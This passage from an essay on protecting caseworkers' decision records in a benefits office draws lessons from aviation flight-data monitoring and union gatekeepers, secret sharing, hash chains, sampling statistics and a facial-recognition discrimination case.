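Such limits can fail in unexpected ways. In May 2026 the NTSB published documents about a UPS cargo plane crash in Louisville that killed 15 people. American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, but the documents included a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies. Members of the public reconstructed the pilots' voices from the image and posted the audio online (Skores, 2026, *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*). One man told NPR that it took him about ten minutes with AI tools (Spokane Public Radio, 2026, *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*). The NTSB temporarily closed its public files on all investigations to look for similar material.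 An office that publishes charts or extracts from sealed records should check what someone could rebuild from them.

### An intermediary who can identify the crew

Voice recorders mainly help investigators after an accident. Airlines use flight-data monitoring to check ordinary flights for early signs of danger, which is closer to what a benefits office might do with its decision records. The CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires airlines to run a monitoring programme for aeroplanes of more than 27 tonnes and to keep it non-punitive.

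The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes the voluntary American version of flight data monitoring. Software searches the data for events such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. Analysts cannot see who was flying, but a "gatekeeper", normally a pilot from the union, can look up the crew for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.

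Under IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), if the airline wants to know why something happened, the union's representative can ask the pilots and report their explanation without naming them. Pilots may decline to talk, and nothing goes on their personal files. The airline can learn who they are only if the whole monitoring group, which includes the union, agrees. The representative must not be a manager who oversees pilots.

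IFALPA supports these conversations because flight data may give an incomplete picture and may not explain why an event occurred. An intermediary could have asked the slow caseworker about the gaps and passed on the explanation before anyone issued a warning.

The CAA's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, calls for a written procedure that management and crew representatives both sign. The procedure should list by job title who may see the data and state when the airline may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a serious continuing safety concern. The intermediary can be an outsider whom both sides accept.

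Accidents come under separate rules, which take precedence over the monitoring programme and may override its promises of anonymity. A benefits office also needs separate rules for monitoring and for complaints. It can look for common problems in a random sample of decisions with the names removed, but a claimant who complains is entitled to an answer about a particular decision.

ALPA has fought wider use of cockpit recordings but supports these programmes, and in March 2026 it backed the FAA's continued collection of information about them (ALPA, 2026). That suggests pilots will accept detailed recording when their own representatives control whether they are identified, although it doesn't show how much the gatekeeper adds to safety. The arrangement also has to be kept up to date as airlines find new uses for the data. The EU aviation regulator's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R*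 (EASA, 2025) recommends protecting crews' identity when airlines use flight data for other purposes too.

### The dispute over cockpit video

The NTSB has asked for cameras in cockpits since 2000, and The Air Current describes the agency's 25 years of letters to the FAA about them as a polite record of "persistent disagreement". ALPA argues that newer large aircraft already record close to 1,000 measurements, which are more objective than pictures. Its safety chairman gave the example of a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 because its rudder moved without a command. Video could not have shown whether the pilot was pushing the pedal or his foot was being moved by it, and might have led investigators to blame him.

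The Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, strengthened the case for cockpit cameras. The fuel switches moved to "cutoff", and the voice recorder captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other denying that he had. The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate* reports that the head of the airlines' international association favours video, and that cockpit footage helped Australian investigators establish that a pilot was distracted before a 2023 helicopter crash. But an expert panel advised the FAA in August 2025 not to require cameras, and the agency was still reviewing that advice a year later, according to NDTV's *flydubai Scare Renews Debate Over Cockpit Video Recorders*.

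The benefits office faces a milder version of this choice, between taking screenshots and storing display data. ALPA's argument is stronger there because the office can store the exact score and page layout, whereas no aircraft sensor records a pilot's hand reaching for a switch.

### Sealing the name

The office can keep names out of ordinary use by giving each decision record a code and separately storing the table that links codes to people. Records pseudonymised in this way are still personal data under the GDPR.

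If the employer alone holds the table, the code protects staff only as long as the employer chooses to respect it. The office can instead encrypt the table and split the key between several holders. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any two of three holders rebuild the key, while one holder alone learns nothing. It hides the key K in the equation of a line:

f(x) = K + a·x (mod p)

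Here a is a random number, p is a prime number larger than K, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose K is 7, a is 3 and p is 11. Management receives f(1) = 10, the staff council receives f(2) = 2, and an outside trustee receives f(3) = 5. Any two points determine the line and therefore K. A holder who knows only that f(1) = 10 cannot rule out any key, because for every possible K there is a value of a that fits. Real keys have nearly 80 digits.

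When management, the staff council and the trustee each hold a share of the key, the first two can reveal a name together, and the trustee can break a deadlock or step in if either loses its share. But if one key covers the whole table, any two holders who rebuild it can read every name. The office should therefore give each entry its own key, so that an inquiry into one decision reveals only one person.

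### When someone may open a record

Three events could justify opening a record: a complaint or request from the claimant, an incident such as a faulty score, and a random draw. A manager's general curiosity about the team would not be enough.

The draw has to be random in practice, or a manager could keep selecting the same person while claiming the choice was random. Management and the staff council can each pick a long random number and exchange hashes of the numbers before revealing them, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The software then uses the sum of the two numbers to select the records.

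Two-party approval means that neither side can open sealed information alone. It makes sense for names and for suspected misconduct, but it would be wrong for a claimant's own complaint because a staff council could then block an answer the claimant is entitled to. The reviewer of a complaint should be able to open the record at once, with the name still sealed unless someone needs to question the caseworker.

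Each time someone opens a record, the system should log their name, the record, the parts they opened and their reason. Under the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(3) Handling of flight recorder recordings*, airlines should similarly keep information on each use of cockpit images, along with evidence that the crew consented. The people who open records should not control this log. Because the log also describes employees, it should leave out how long a reviewer spent on each page.

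Caseworkers should be able to see their own records without asking a manager. They could then check a disputed figure or notice that they often miss late documents. Each record also contains a claimant's data, so the office should hide details the caseworker no longer needs and log each time a caseworker opens a record, too.

Managers can do much of their work with team figures. The FAA found that combined data had been more useful than detailed data from single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. But team averages can reveal one person's figures. Suppose four caseworkers, who handle equal numbers of claims, average 5.25 minutes per decision. The next week one is on leave and the other three, working at their usual speed, average four minutes. The manager can calculate that the absent caseworker averages 4 × 5.25 − 3 × 4 = 9 minutes. The office should publish such figures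 only for larger groups, and not for overlapping groups that differ by one or two people.

Some decisions need a more detailed record than others, and the Decision Event Schema's tiers reflect this. The office could keep a full record whenever a claimant might lose money and a short one for a change of address. It should set the level of detail before the caseworker decides. If opening an investigation created a full record and closing the claim created a short one, a caseworker who disliked scrutiny would have a reason to close claims.

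### What a sample of 60 can find

Random draws can reveal careless approval without anyone opening most of the records. Suppose staff approved 5% of decisions without reviewing them, and that checking a case always reveals this. The probability that a random sample of 60 contains at least one such decision is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. On average the sample would contain three. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a month would leave 99.4% of its records sealed.

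The assumption that checking always reveals a careless approval is generous, because reviewers often cannot tell from a record whether someone thought about what they opened. If reviewers recognise only half of the careless approvals, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%, and the office would need to check 119 cases to get back to 95%. If the problem is rarer, with a true rate of 1%, the office would have to open 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding one, even with perfect checking.

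A sample like this tests the office much better than it tests individuals. With 20 caseworkers, 60 cases is about three each. If one caseworker approved 5% of claims without review, a sample of three would include one of those claims only about 14% of the time. The sample is therefore nearly useless for ranking staff, which is an advantage when the aim is to avoid monitoring individual workers.

### Codes in a small team

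Replacing names with codes hides little in a team of four whose rota everyone knows. Suppose each caseworker keeps the same code all week and has a different day off. There are 24 ways to match the codes to the people. On Monday the missing code must belong to the person who is off, which leaves six possible matches. Tuesday's missing code leaves two, and by Wednesday the manager knows whose code is whose.

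A new code for every decision prevents this, because the manager cannot link one day's records to the next. But if only one person works before nine o'clock, a decision at 8:40 still identifies them. The office could show managers the date without the time, or combine several teams' records. CEN's draft logging standard describes de-identification as altering data so that nobody can identify a person "directly or indirectly", and a staff code alone would not achieve that here. IFALPA's template leaves the airline and the union to define "identifiable data" together, because combinations of harmless-looking data can identify a pilot.

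In many offices the manager assigns the claims and so knows who handled each one. Sealing cannot hide from that manager who made a particular decision, but it can still stop them from collecting a year of one person's decisions and comparing them with a colleague's.

### Hash chains and deletion

Sealed records are only useful if people can trust that nobody has changed them. A hash chain can show this. The hash of each entry is

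h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

In this formula, r_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, || joins the two, and H is the function that computes the hash. A tiny change in the input gives a completely different hash. If someone later rewrites entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who recalculates the chain will also notice if someone has removed an entry from the middle or swapped two entries.

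The office could still rewrite an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, producing a consistent but false chain. If it sends the latest hash to the staff council and an outside auditor every evening, a chain rewritten later would not match the hash they hold. Changes made before the evening hash goes out can still escape notice. One early design that Solozobov describes makes changes to entries from before a break-in detectable, but cannot physically stop an intruder from deleting those entries or adding false ones afterwards. Like any log, the chain cannot show that an entry was true or complete when it was recorded.

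The chain would show that the sentence about April's earnings in the caseworker's record had not changed since 12 May. This would protect the claimant if the office tried to improve its reasons after a complaint, and the caseworker if a manager altered the caseworker's reasons.

Deletion is harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Solozobov notes that unchangeable records conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure, which is why some designs keep the personal data outside the chain. The office can also encrypt each entry with its own key and calculate the chain from the encrypted version:

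c_i = E(k_i, r_i) and h_i = H(h_{i−1} || c_i)

When the retention period ends, the office destroys the key k_i. Nobody can then read the entry, but the chain still passes its check because the encrypted version has not changed. Calculating the chain from readable entries would be a mistake because anyone with the hashes could test guesses about a deleted entry. If the entry contained only a score from 0 to 100, they could find the score by trying all 101 values.

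Destroying a key works only if no copy survives in a backup, and it does not erase data that someone has already decrypted and saved. Future computers might break today's encryption. It is not settled whether destroying the key always counts as erasure under the GDPR. A more cautious design puts only a hash of c_i in the chain. The office can then delete both the key and the encrypted entry, and keep the hash, which reveals nothing about the entry's contents.

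If each part of a record has its own key, the office can also delete each part on its own schedule.

### The caseworker's record under seal

The table shows how these rules apply to the claim that scored 82. "Claims deadline" means the end of the ordinary period for bringing a legal claim.

| Field | Holder | Trigger for opening | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, typed reason and later entries | Claim file | Any work on the claim | Claims deadline |
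| Displayed score, warning, inputs, and model and interface versions | Records unit | Complaint, request, incident or random draw | Claims deadline |
| Documents opened and not opened | Records unit, sealed | Complaint, request, incident or random draw | Claims deadline |
| Exact click times | Records unit, sealed | Dispute over the order of events, or suspected misconduct | Six months, then only the order |
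| Automatic system log | IT security | Fault or security incident | Six months |
| Link between code and name | Key split between management, staff council and trustee | Need to question the caseworker, or suspected serious misconduct | Claims deadline |
| Team averages | Team manager | Monthly report, large groups only | Six weeks |
| Log of who opened the record | Data protection officer, with a copy for the staff council | Monthly check, or request by the caseworker or claimant | One year |

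Suppose the claimant complains that nobody read the employer's letter. Without knowing the caseworker's name, the reviewer can see from the displayed page and the list of documents how easy the letter was to miss, and can recommend a clearer warning about new documents. The reviewer can also ask the caseworker, through the intermediary, why they did not open the letter.

The choice and reason stay in the ordinary file because the next caseworker needs them to understand the claim. But a manager with access to all claim files could copy the reasons into a spreadsheet, so the office would have to limit bulk searches and exports as well as individual access.

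### Who controls the keys

All of this depends on who runs the software. An employer whose IT department operates the system can copy the data before it is encrypted or install a second log that nobody has agreed to. The split key would then protect only the official copy. An outside body could run the key system, and an independent expert could periodically inspect the whole installation, including the claim page.

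Rules are needed where technology cannot prevent misuse. IFALPA's template lets both sides audit the programme, requires that people who misuse data be held accountable, and allows either side to cancel the agreement after a proven breach. The threat of cancellation is less useful in a benefits office, because the law and claimants' rights require many of the records whether or not staff still trust their employer. The works agreement could instead require the employer to delete any improperly obtained figures and withdraw a warning based on them, although a court might still admit the underlying data as evidence.

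Aviation's compromise also grew out of strong unions. A small office without staff representatives has no obvious person to hold the second share of the key. An ombudsman or outside trustee could hold it, but would know less about the work and have less reason to resist a persistent employer.

### Negligence that needs a response

Sealing records must not protect people who seriously neglect their duties. If reviewers could open them only after a complaint, Cigna's rapid denials might never have come to light, because so few patients appeal.

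The office could adopt the event searches used in flight-data monitoring. Software could look for a short list of agreed events, such as a caseworker stopping payments without opening any document, and report them to the intermediary without naming the caseworker. The intermediary would ask for an explanation. If several similar cases had no good explanation, two of the three keyholders could release the caseworker's name for a disciplinary inquiry.

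Software that examines every record is a form of continuous monitoring. It is much narrower than a page of individual averages, because it reports only events that both sides have agreed are serious. But the list of events could grow until it covered most of the job, so any addition should need the staff council's consent.

Requiring unanimity to release the name would be too strict. It gives each member of the group a veto, and IFALPA can only promise that the union will "normally" agree. Airlines can also rely on separate accident investigations, but a benefits office may have no other way to stop a caseworker who keeps cutting off payments without looking. A two-out-of-three vote allows the name to be released when either management or the staff council refuses.

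### When missing identities hide discrimination

Removing identities can also make discrimination impossible to detect, as the British *Bridges* case shows. South Wales Police scanned crowds with cameras and compared faces with a watchlist. To protect passers-by, the system almost immediately deleted the face data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the scheme in court.

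In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their duty to consider equality, because they had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They could examine the people it had flagged, but they could not determine the race and sex of everyone it had scanned because of the deletion. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not consider that sufficient.

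A benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose it finds that it wrongly investigated 40 women and 20 men. If it assessed 1,000 women and 500 men, it wrongly investigated 4% of each group. If it assessed 500 of each, it wrongly investigated 8% of the women and 4% of the men. An office that kept details only of the people it investigated could not tell which had happened.

If older caseworkers receive most of the warnings, someone has to match the warnings to caseworkers' ages and compare them with the number of people in each age group to find out whether older staff are treated unfairly. Destroying every link between codes and people would protect employees from ranking but would also remove this evidence.

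The office should therefore keep the links sealed until it has checked for discrimination. A statistician outside line management could hold the group data, match them with the coded records and report only totals. Data on ethnicity, health or disability need an additional legal justification under the GDPR. Totals for very small groups could also re-identify people. For a team of four, the office may have to combine data from several teams or years to check for discrimination without revealing who is who.
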